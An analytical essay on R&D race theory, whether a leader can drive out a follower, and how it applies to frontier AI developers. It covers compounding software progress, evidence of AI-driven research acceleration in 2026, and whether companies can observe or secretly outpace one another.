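The two terms in the brackets represent two reasons to do research. Effort may produce the discovery immediately, which would raise the firm's payoff from V to P. If it doesn't, it still adds to the firm's knowledge, which may help later. Both reasons usually weaken as the firm's knowledge grows. A firm that will probably win anyway has a V close to P, so it gains less by winning today, and more knowledge adds little to its already high chance of winning. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

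A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prize is 1, effort u costs ½u², there is no discounting, and the firms' stocks of knowledge stay fixed. Only the leader has any knowledge.

| What the leader's knowledge does | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Adds 1 to its hazard rate | 0.40 | 0.78 | 64% |
| Doubles the effect of its effort | 0.93 | 0.82 | 70% |

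In the second row, the follower works almost twice as hard as the leader. Its expected payoff has fallen from 0.33 to 0.22, so it has more to gain by winning now. The leader still wins more often because its knowledge more than makes up for its lower effort.

The third row uses a different hazard rate, in which knowledge helps only by making current effort more productive. The leader then works harder than the follower. Doraszelski expected such a change to shift his results towards increasing dominance, and he acknowledged that his formula lets a firm with enough knowledge win without doing any more work. Whether the follower outspends the leader therefore depends on whether past research can lead to the discovery by itself or only makes new research more productive.

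### What the numerical solutions show

The full model has no closed-form solution, so Doraszelski solved it numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters. He excluded about 3% because the approximations were poor. He also excluded fewer than 1% that contradicted some of his results, and attributed those contradictions to numerical errors.

In the half of the combinations with a linear hazard rate (ψ = 1), the follower outspent the leader at every position Doraszelski checked. The other half had increasing returns to knowledge (ψ = 2), and the follower did so in only 13% of them. With ψ = 2, raising the stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03γ to the hazard rate, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09γ. The firm that already knows more therefore gains more from its next unit of knowledge. Early in the race, this can outweigh the pure knowledge effect, so the leader spends more. In Doraszelski's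 main example, the follower always spends more once the two stocks add up to 0.64, about 60% of the total at which they would eventually settle.

The gap can close even while the leader is spending more, because the firm with the larger stock loses more to forgetting. At a rate of 20% a year, a firm with a stock of 0.4 loses 0.08 a year and a firm with 0.1 loses 0.02. With increasing returns, the gap narrowed at every position in 68% of the combinations.

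A follower that closes the gap is still less likely to win than the leader. In one simulation with a linear hazard rate, the leader began with one and a half times the stock at which both firms would settle, and the follower began with nothing. The follower worked harder throughout, while the leader let its stock shrink. The follower won 28% of the time over the whole race, compared with 14% if the race had ended almost immediately.

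A firm may also work harder when its rival makes progress, even if the firm is behind. According to Doraszelski, a stronger rival will probably end the race soon, so the firm expects to bear the cost of high effort only briefly. This response is more common when the firm already has a lot of knowledge or the prize is large. In his main linear example, firms always reduce their effort as the rival learns more if the prize is made ten times smaller, and always increase it if the prize is made ten times larger.

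### Why Doraszelski's follower never quits

One version of the model sets λ to zero, so the hazard rate depends only on accumulated research, as in the 1983 proof of epsilon-preemption. The follower quits at once in the 1983 model, but in this version it stays and spends more than the leader.

The difference comes from the cost of staying in the race. In the 1983 model, a firm pays the full rate or leaves for good. In Doraszelski's, a firm can reduce its effort to zero, pay nothing, keep what remains of its knowledge and start again later. It therefore never expects a loss, so the condition that the race is too costly for two firms fails, and the leader cannot drive its rival out by carrying on. A fixed running cost could change this, as in Vickers's staged race, but Doraszelski did not include one.

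### A leader that puts work off

A leader may also be slow because it procrastinates. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a leader that needs one more breakthrough before a deadline and a chaser that needs two. Only the leader gives too much weight to immediate costs.

Suppose the prize is 10, research costs 3 per unit of time, the hazard rate is 1, and the leader counts everything in the future at half its value. If W is what the leader can expect by waiting, the leader works only when ½(10 − W) is at least 3, so W must be 4 or less. Without a rival, W is that low only in the last 0.85 units of time before the deadline. But if the follower makes its first breakthrough and keeps working, W is at most 3.5, so the leader starts work at once.

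The chaser works from the start but gives up if it has not made its first breakthrough by a certain date, because too little time remains to make two. Chen and Liu found that the chaser never gives up earlier when the organiser keeps the chaser's first breakthrough secret. A secret breakthrough is worth more to the chaser because it does not prompt the leader to work harder.

### How well the evidence fits

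Doraszelski opens with two cases. In one, Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome in 1998 as the underdog. The Human Genome Project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and working much faster in 1999. Doraszelski writes that Celera still beat it by completing a draft in 2000, but the two announced their drafts together that June. The case shows a follower that did not give up, but the leader also sped up, and Doraszelski does not compare what they spent.

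His other case is Intel's response to Transmeta, which in 2000 unveiled a low-power chip compatible with Intel's. Intel promised to match the chip's power consumption in the first half of 2001 and to take the lead in 2002 or 2003. But Intel was behind on only one feature of one kind of chip, and its promises are weaker evidence of effort than spending would be.

Doraszelski also cites five studies of industries, three of which examine how firms react to competition. Grabowski and Baxter found that chemical firms raised research spending when their rivals did, and Meron and Caves found similar reactions among major firms in a sample of 28 American manufacturing industries. Scherer found that firms with larger domestic sales in more concentrated markets reacted more aggressively to imports. These findings count against the idea that competition makes firms give up but do not show that followers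 outspend leaders, since a leader may also react to its rival's spending.

The other two studies measure which firms are behind, so they address the question more directly. Khanna found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier, and Lerner found that disk-drive firms that trailed the leader were more likely to innovate. Firms in both industries release one product after another and can sell an inferior product while they work on the next. These industries are therefore poor tests of a race for a single patent, but they suggest that a follower might stay even when research is expensive, because second place may be profitable and there may be another race.

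### When second place pays

The effect of a second prize depends on whether a firm has to stay in the race to collect it. In the numerical example used for the 1983 proof, the prize is 10, research costs 6 per unit of time, and two level firms each expect to lose 2.5 if both stay to the end. Suppose that a firm still in the race when its rival makes the discovery receives a second prize of L. Each level firm has an even chance of receiving it, so its expected profit becomes

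−2.5 + L/2.

When the second prize L is above 5, both firms can stay in the race without expecting to lose money, so a tiny lead no longer drives the follower out. The preemption proof fails here because it assumes that two firms lose money if both stay. A follower that starts 0.1 behind needs a slightly larger second prize, about 5.2, because it expects to lose 3.1 without one and would collect it 59% of the time. With a second prize of 3, the follower would still expect a loss, though a smaller one, and would quit.

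A reward that the loser receives even after quitting can make each firm want to quit first and leave the research to the other. Suppose that either firm can copy the discovery and earn 3 without doing any more research. The leader, with its head start of 0.1, expects 1.6 if it races alone but 3 if it quits and the follower continues. The follower would be willing to continue alone, for an expected profit of 1, but it would also rather quit and earn 3. The 1983 proof relies on the leader preferring to stay a little longer to have the race to itself, and that step fails here. The follower may still quit, but perhaps because it expects to copy the discovery rather than because the leader has beaten it.

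The second prize in Doraszelski's model is of this kind. As it rises towards the value of the first prize, firms spend less, and the contest turns from a race into a waiting game. He found that the follower works harder when the hazard rate is linear, whether the loser gets nothing, 20% or 80% of the winner's payoff.

### When there is another race

Firms that expect to compete again care about the position a race leaves them in. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose positions keep changing with effort and luck. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. Suppose a leader earns 10 and its follower nothing. If two level firms would earn 3 each, the leader would lose 7 by being caught and the follower would gain only 3, so the leader has more reason to work. If level firms would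 earn 6 each, perhaps because their products appeal to different buyers, the leader would lose 4 and the follower would gain 6, so the follower has more reason to work.

The cost of effort gives the leader another reason to stay ahead, because if level firms have to work hard, both save money when the gap is wide. But the firms' expectations can be self-fulfilling, and Budd and colleagues found equilibria in which the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader.

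A successful product can also make its owner less eager to replace it. Rasmusen explains that in a 1985 model by Reinganum, the incumbent spends less than its challengers because each new invention ends the income from its existing product. If the old product earns 4 a year and the new one would earn 10, the incumbent gains 6 by inventing it and a challenger gains 10. The model gives the incumbent no technical lead or other advantage in the next race.

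In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) modeled a leader whose technical lead can grow. Each innovation cuts the leader's costs a little further, and a follower must draw level before it can move ahead. When innovations are small and the firms' products differ, a follower n steps behind works about n times as hard as the leader. This happens because a single success takes the follower to the frontier, however far behind it is, while the leader advances only one step. The firms' combined profits don't explain the follower's extra effort, since in this model they are always higher when one firm is ahead. When Aghion and colleagues made catching up harder at larger gaps, followers did less research and leaders did more.

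If the products are identical, a level firm earns nothing, so catching up brings no immediate profit. A follower may still try, because it can take the lead afterwards. In a simplified version in which nobody can get more than one step ahead, suppose that the leader earns 1 a year, the interest rate is 3%, effort x costs ½x², and the follower can catch up only through its own research. Solving the equations gives:

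| Position | Effort | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0 | 7.3 |
| Level | 1.38 | 5.9 |
| One step behind | 0.56 | 5.3 |

The leader does nothing because it cannot extend its lead. The follower draws level after 1.8 years on average, and being behind is worth almost three-quarters as much as being ahead. But in the identical-product case, the follower's effort is close to zero when innovations are very small.

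The proof of epsilon-preemption fails in these models because a lucky follower can overtake the leader before the race ends, as in the 1983 model of a two-stage race.

A series of separate patent races can instead keep the follower in by making victory more valuable, even though defeat still pays nothing. Suppose the firms repeat the 1983 example several times, and the winner of each race starts the next one slightly ahead. In the last race the firm behind quits at once, so the loser of the second-to-last race gets nothing. But winning that race is worth 11 instead of 10, because the winner can also expect a profit of 1 from having the last race to itself. Each further race to come adds another 1. With six more to come, winning the current race is worth 16, which is enough for two level firms to make money, and a follower only slightly behind stays in.

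When firms compete repeatedly, either the leader or the follower may work harder. In Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), a firm may invest when it is far enough ahead to make its lead last, or when it is behind and wants to regain the lead. Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are close. Laboratory results give less support to the idea that followers invest to catch up. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo found that in most versions of their experiment one player gained an entrenched lead, and that players invested most when they were close. They could explain this pattern by allowing for players' mistakes.

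### When the leader can run out of money

A leader can deter its rival only if it can pay for what it threatens to do. Osborne has an exercise on this in his step race, where taking one step costs 1 and taking two at once costs 4. When each side has three steps left and A moves first, A wins at a total cost of 3, but only because B knows that A would spend 5 if it had to.

Now suppose that A's debt can never exceed 3, while B has no limit. A can still afford three single steps, but not to speed up. If A takes one step, B can take one too, which leaves each with two to go. A can take only one step on its next move, and B would finish by taking two. A cannot win by starting, so it does not start, and B wins with three single steps. A would need a debt limit of 5 to win, even though winning would cost it only 3.

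In the 1983 model, the leader doesn't need to speed up, but it does need enough money to last until the discovery. Suppose that in the numerical example the leader has a head start of 0.001 and can spend 12 in total, while the follower has unlimited funds. If both stayed in, the chance that the leader would run out of money before either made the discovery would be less than 2%. Yet that small chance is enough to make the leader quit instead of the follower. At the start, if both stay as long as they can, the leader expects to lose 2.55 and the follower expects to lose 2.44, because the follower might have the race to itself later. As the groundwork proceeds, the follower is the first to expect to break even, so the leader quits.

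The epsilon-preemption argument fails here because a leader past its break-even point may not stay for good. A larger head start would protect the leader in this example, since the advantage of having more money is worth only about 0.13. If instead the follower may run out of money, the leader has even less reason to leave.

### When firms do not know each other's costs

If the follower does not know the leader's costs, it cannot work out which firm will break even first, so the 1983 proof fails. Osborne expected such firms to compete for a time, as did Fudenberg and colleagues.

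Consider two level firms in a race with room for only one, neither of which can make the discovery yet. Staying in the race costs each of them $1 million a month, and having the race to itself is worth v million dollars to a firm, after its own later costs. Each firm knows its own v. It knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A firm should stay for as long as v, multiplied by the chance per month that the rival is about to quit, covers the monthly cost. If both firms follow the same rule, a firm quits after

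−v − 10 ln(1 − v/10)

months. A firm with a v of 2 quits after about a week, one with 5 after nearly two months, and one with 8 after about eight months. Neither firm learns anything directly about the other's costs, but each month that the rival remains is evidence that it is strong. Eventually the weaker firm leaves.

A tiny lead would make little difference here, because its effect on the value of the race is much smaller than the firms' uncertainty about each other. A large lead could still make the follower quit at once if the firms know enough about each other to rule out the follower breaking even first.

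## What compounding AI research does to a lead

In the 1983 model, both firms gain experience at the same speed. AI developers differ because their own products can do some of the research, so a developer with better systems can improve its next ones faster. This may well increase its lead in capability without necessarily increasing its lead in time.

### The feedback loop

AI software, in this context, means everything other than hardware that makes AI systems better, including algorithms, training methods and data. Let E be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let I be all the research input so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times E doubles for each doubling of I. (This r has nothing to do with the discount rate in earlier formulas.) In suitable units,

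E = I^r.

If AI systems do all the research, new input arrives at a rate proportional to E, so dI/dt = E. Differentiating the first equation and replacing I with E^(1/r) gives

dE/dt = r E^(2 − 1/r).

The growth rate of E is therefore r E^(1 − 1/r). Better systems do more research, which raises the growth rate, but further improvements become harder to find, which lowers it. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and efficiency grows by a constant percentage. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so small differences in r add up quickly:

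| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is a fuller version of this one. It can be written as

dE/dt = k E^(1 + λα − β).

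Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and α is the weight of research labour, as opposed to computing power for experiments. The model holds computing power fixed, so extra labour has diminishing returns. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, and the ratio λα/β replaces r. Forethought also assumes a limit to how efficient software can become, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that limit.

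### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A developer's time lead is how long its rival will take to reach the developer's current level. Its capability lead is how much better its systems are than the rival's on a given date. If two developers have the same chips and methods, and each one's progress depends only on its own software, the follower passes through the same levels as the leader at the same speeds, but later.

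The arithmetic is simplest if capability grows at a rate equal to its own square, dE/dt = E². The equation above approaches this form as r becomes very large, which would mean that improvements never get harder to find. The solution is E = 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at date T. In this example, T is 10 for the leader and 10.1 for the follower.

| Date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | When the follower reaches the leader's level |
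|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 10.09 |

The leader's systems go from 10% better to 11 times as good, yet the follower is 0.1 behind throughout.

The time lead is also constant for any other value of r. If r is 1.2, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t)⁶, so the ratio grows even faster, from 1.8 at date 9 to 64 at date 9.9. If r is 1, the ratio stays constant, and if r is below 1, it shrinks towards 1. In reality, capability cannot grow to infinity. As the leader nears the limit that Forethought assumes, its progress slows and the follower's capability catches up.

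Compounding therefore preserves the ranking of two developers that differ only in when they started, as the 1983 proof requires. The 1983 model can already represent compounding, because it lets the hazard rate rise arbitrarily steeply with time in the race. A steeper rise makes the same time lead more valuable. In the numerical example, the hazard rate after the groundwork was 2, and a follower that started 0.1 late would win 41% of the time if it stayed in the race. If the hazard rate jumped to 20 instead, the leader would have an 86% chance of finishing before the follower completed its groundwork, and the follower would win only 7% of the time.

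### What could change the time lead

Compounding also makes a time lead harder to close. When capability grows at a rate equal to its own square, a developer at level E has 1/E units of time left before it finishes. At date 9 the leader has 1 unit left and the follower has 1.1, so the follower would have to work 10% faster from then on to finish at the same time. At date 9.9 it would have to work twice as fast, and at date 9.99, 11 times as fast.

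The leader can lengthen its lead if better systems bring in more revenue and the revenue buys more chips. If extra computing power made the leader 10% faster from date 9, it would finish at 9.91 instead of 10, and its lead would almost double, to 0.19. Revenue has been growing fast enough to matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 to date. But revenue can help a follower as well as a leader. Todd also finds that OpenAI started with more revenue than Anthropic but has grown it only three- to four-fold a year, compared with about 10-fold for Anthropic.

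A shortage of computing power shortens the lead if it delays the leader until a fixed date. Suppose neither developer can get beyond a capability of 10 without new chips, which reach both at date 9.95. The leader reaches that capability at date 9.9 and has to wait, while the follower reaches it at date 10 and continues immediately, so the lead falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the chips came at date 10 or later, the lead would disappear. A shortage that slows each developer by the same amount at the same level of capability leaves the time lead unchanged. Spillovers, such as published methods that the follower can copy, would also shorten the lead.

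### Whether r is above 1

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on several measurements of efficiency. One study of language models found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). An informal analysis found that the cost of running models of a given standard halved every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running. Using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research input, it concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than input, which would put r above 1.

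The data do not establish whether r exceeds 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. If research input doubles every six months, r is 0.75 when efficiency doubles every eight months and 1.5 when it doubles every four. After adjusting for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter, Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives only about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate further after AI systems had taken over the research.

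The estimates may also be too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some algorithms save little computing power in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Companies have been making their training runs larger, so the measured gains partly reflect the extra computing power and would be smaller if chips were held fixed. In his made-up example, a year's efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold by the usual measure but 2.5-fold with computing power held constant. A correction of that size would cut the growth rate by about a quarter and lower r from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson expects the real bias to be much smaller because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks them to publish the data needed to settle the question.

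It is also hard to decide what to count as research input. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A count of researchers may miss much of the work that went into the data, and it is unclear how much AI systems could speed that work up. However, Patel and Han's runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, and if Davidson is right about scale, small runs understate the value of some algorithms.

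### How large an acceleration could be

Even if r is below 1, handing research over to AI systems can produce a one-time speedup. For its simulations, Forethought supposes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought expects software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because the computing power for experiments stays the same. Part of the evidence is a survey of just five AI researchers, whose estimates of the effect on overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

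Forethought then ran the model many times with parameter values drawn from its ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within a year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. These figures describe a single developer with a fixed stock of chips. In a simulation of two developers with the same parameters, the follower would accelerate in the same way and remain the same length of time behind.

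The delay could still matter much more than it does today. If ten years of progress happened in one year, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at recent rates. Whether developers care more about the lead in time or in capability depends on what they are racing for.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Some acceleration has already happened. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the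 preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The public evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

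An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress for everyone without any feedback loop.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) reasons that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, about four- to nine-fold. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates the current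 increase at around ten-fold. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though he assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

On Cotra's assumptions, a leader whose systems do twice as much research labour as its rival's would improve its algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast if both had the same computing power for experiments. METR's result does not show that r is above 1, because a one-off gain from automation would also speed up progress. A better test would be whether doubling times keep shortening while computing power stays fixed, but developers have kept adding chips.

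### Evidence from pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss, expressed as log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to use the measure for shared safety limits, and he acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase that it had held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that made major advances in mathematics.

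In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's held-out dataset was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A seven-fold change in loss is also not a seven-fold change in capability.

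In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He stresses that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

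Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. This suggests that a richer rival could not overtake Anthropic just by paying for a larger training run. But Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, including experiments.

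### Why none of this measures the gap between rivals

All these figures track how fast developers are moving, but none reliably measures the distance between them. The two companies' loss curves use different text and units, so Kaplan warned readers to compare only their shapes (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This may mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

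Kaplan's chart of the capability index comes closest to comparing the two companies because it puts both on one scale. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had internal models that scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 181.8 in September, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November. Taken literally, these scores put OpenAI two to three months behind. But Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available ones. The chart also compares unreleased Anthropic models with a released OpenAI model. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in November, and Anthropic does not know how it would score.

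## Whether AI developers can watch and overtake one another

A tiny lead drives a follower out only if the follower can see that it is behind and is sure it will stay behind. AI developers can see each other's products clearly but have a poor view of each other's research. The lead has also changed several times since 2024.

### What rivals can see

Anyone can test a released model, so a developer learns within days how good its rivals' newest products are, but it learns much less about what they are working on. Kaplan writes that companies rarely share figures such as pretraining loss, and Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see inside AI companies.

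METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what a company tries to protect. METR's researchers saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. A rival reading the published version therefore learns that Anthropic has sped up, but not what might slow it down.

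Companies can also be vaguer in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A rival who read only the public version could not have told whether the factor was close to 2 or well below it.

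Outside reviews also arrive late. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Even full access to a company may not show how fast it is progressing. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A developer in that position would struggle to tell how far ahead it is, even if it could see everything its rival was doing.

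Computing budgets are no easier to observe. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train Claude, and that companies keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their figures. He disclosed that "most" of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this wording allows for the largest ones to have used more.

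Independent estimates of developers' computing power have to rely on information about who owns and rents which chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power each developer uses, which can differ substantially from what it owns. Google, for example, rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so Google's researchers cannot use them.

The 1983 proof requires firms to know each other's positions but not their methods. An AI company could in principle reveal how good its internal models are without revealing how it built them, but so far companies have mostly kept both secret.

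### How far internal models run ahead

Kaplan's article made it possible to estimate how out of date the public picture is. It gives scores for three unreleased Claude models on Anthropic's capability index, which 机器之心 sets beside the released ones:

| Month in 2026 | Best released Claude model | Unreleased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
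| November | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic released the first public Claude model better than the August one, Opus 5.5, in late September, after a lag of one to two months. The September model has stayed ahead for longer, at least two months. It scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and no public Claude model had matched it by early December.

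OpenAI's figures suggest a similar lag. Its unreleased November model had a pretraining loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate of improvement that METR fitted to OpenAI's recent data, 0.156 a year, the difference equals a little over two months of progress. The companies chose which models to disclose, so the real lags could be longer.

People who see only a company's public models can also misjudge how fast it is moving. The scores of the internal models rule out the claim that the Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from the public models alone.

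If a developer's results take two months to become visible, a follower that doubled its pace would gain two months on the leader before its first result could be seen. OpenAI may be only two to three months behind Anthropic, so this lag could hide most of an attempt to catch up. But the lag helps only a follower that can speed up, and one already using all its chips and staff may be unable to speed up much.

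### A model in which rivals see only what has been deployed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether such a lag would stop two AI companies from agreeing to hold back. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. A disaster is possible only when at least one company's capability is ahead of safety research. It could then happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

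A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β. Its own progress therefore raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them, and equal progress by both raises them. In the simplest case, the hazard rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever a company is ahead of safety research. If both can see each other at all times, the results are as follows:

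- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two level companies cannot keep to the safe pace, because each would do better by racing.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and holding back are both equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, holding back is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the equilibrium with restraint, a leader may slow down or stop to let the follower catch up, which is almost the reverse of epsilon-preemption. The leader does this because the follower will also keep to the safe pace once they are level. If the follower would race regardless, slowing down would give the leader only a short period of safety in exchange for its lead. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against such a rival is worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing.

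The paper then adds the lag, so that a new model becomes visible only after a time L, when the company deploys it. The model brings in profits and creates risk only from then on. Each company keeps to the safe pace as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival doing the same. Otherwise, it races forever. A company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can see the change, and it keeps that lead because both companies develop at full speed once the rival responds.

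With a discount rate r and a constant λ, keeping to the safe pace is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times current annual profit. Secretly racing is worth

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The part with a on its own is what the company earns before its rival notices, and the part with b is what it earns afterwards.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, r is 0.6 and g is 0.5, with time in years. Restraint is worth 2.86 years of current profit. If λ is 0.3, secretly racing is worth 2.60 when the lag is two months, so both companies hold back. When the lag is a year, secretly racing is worth 3.08, so restraint breaks down. The table shows the longest lag at which restraint can last.

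| Hazard rate of disaster per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | No lag is short enough |
| 0.26 | 1.4 months |
| 0.30 | 7 months |
| 0.35 | 16 months |
| 0.40 | 27 months |
| 0.50 or more | Any lag |

With these made-up numbers, a three-month lag, at the upper end of what the Claude and OpenAI figures suggest, would matter only if the hazard rate were between 0.25 and about 0.27. At lower rates the companies race even without a lag, and at higher rates they can hold back despite it.

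The model probably understates what a company can do with a hidden lead. It assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing until deployment, but Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic already uses its strongest unreleased AI model internally. If that AI model speeds up research, the company gains more ground during the lag than L(1 − g). But internal use may also make the risks arrive sooner, which would make secret racing less attractive. Amodei has suggested keeping each new internal AI model out of capabilities research for some days after training, to leave time for evaluation.

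Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by permanently embedding an outside evaluator. 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators. An evaluator could publicly report how capable a company's internal models are without revealing how the company built them.

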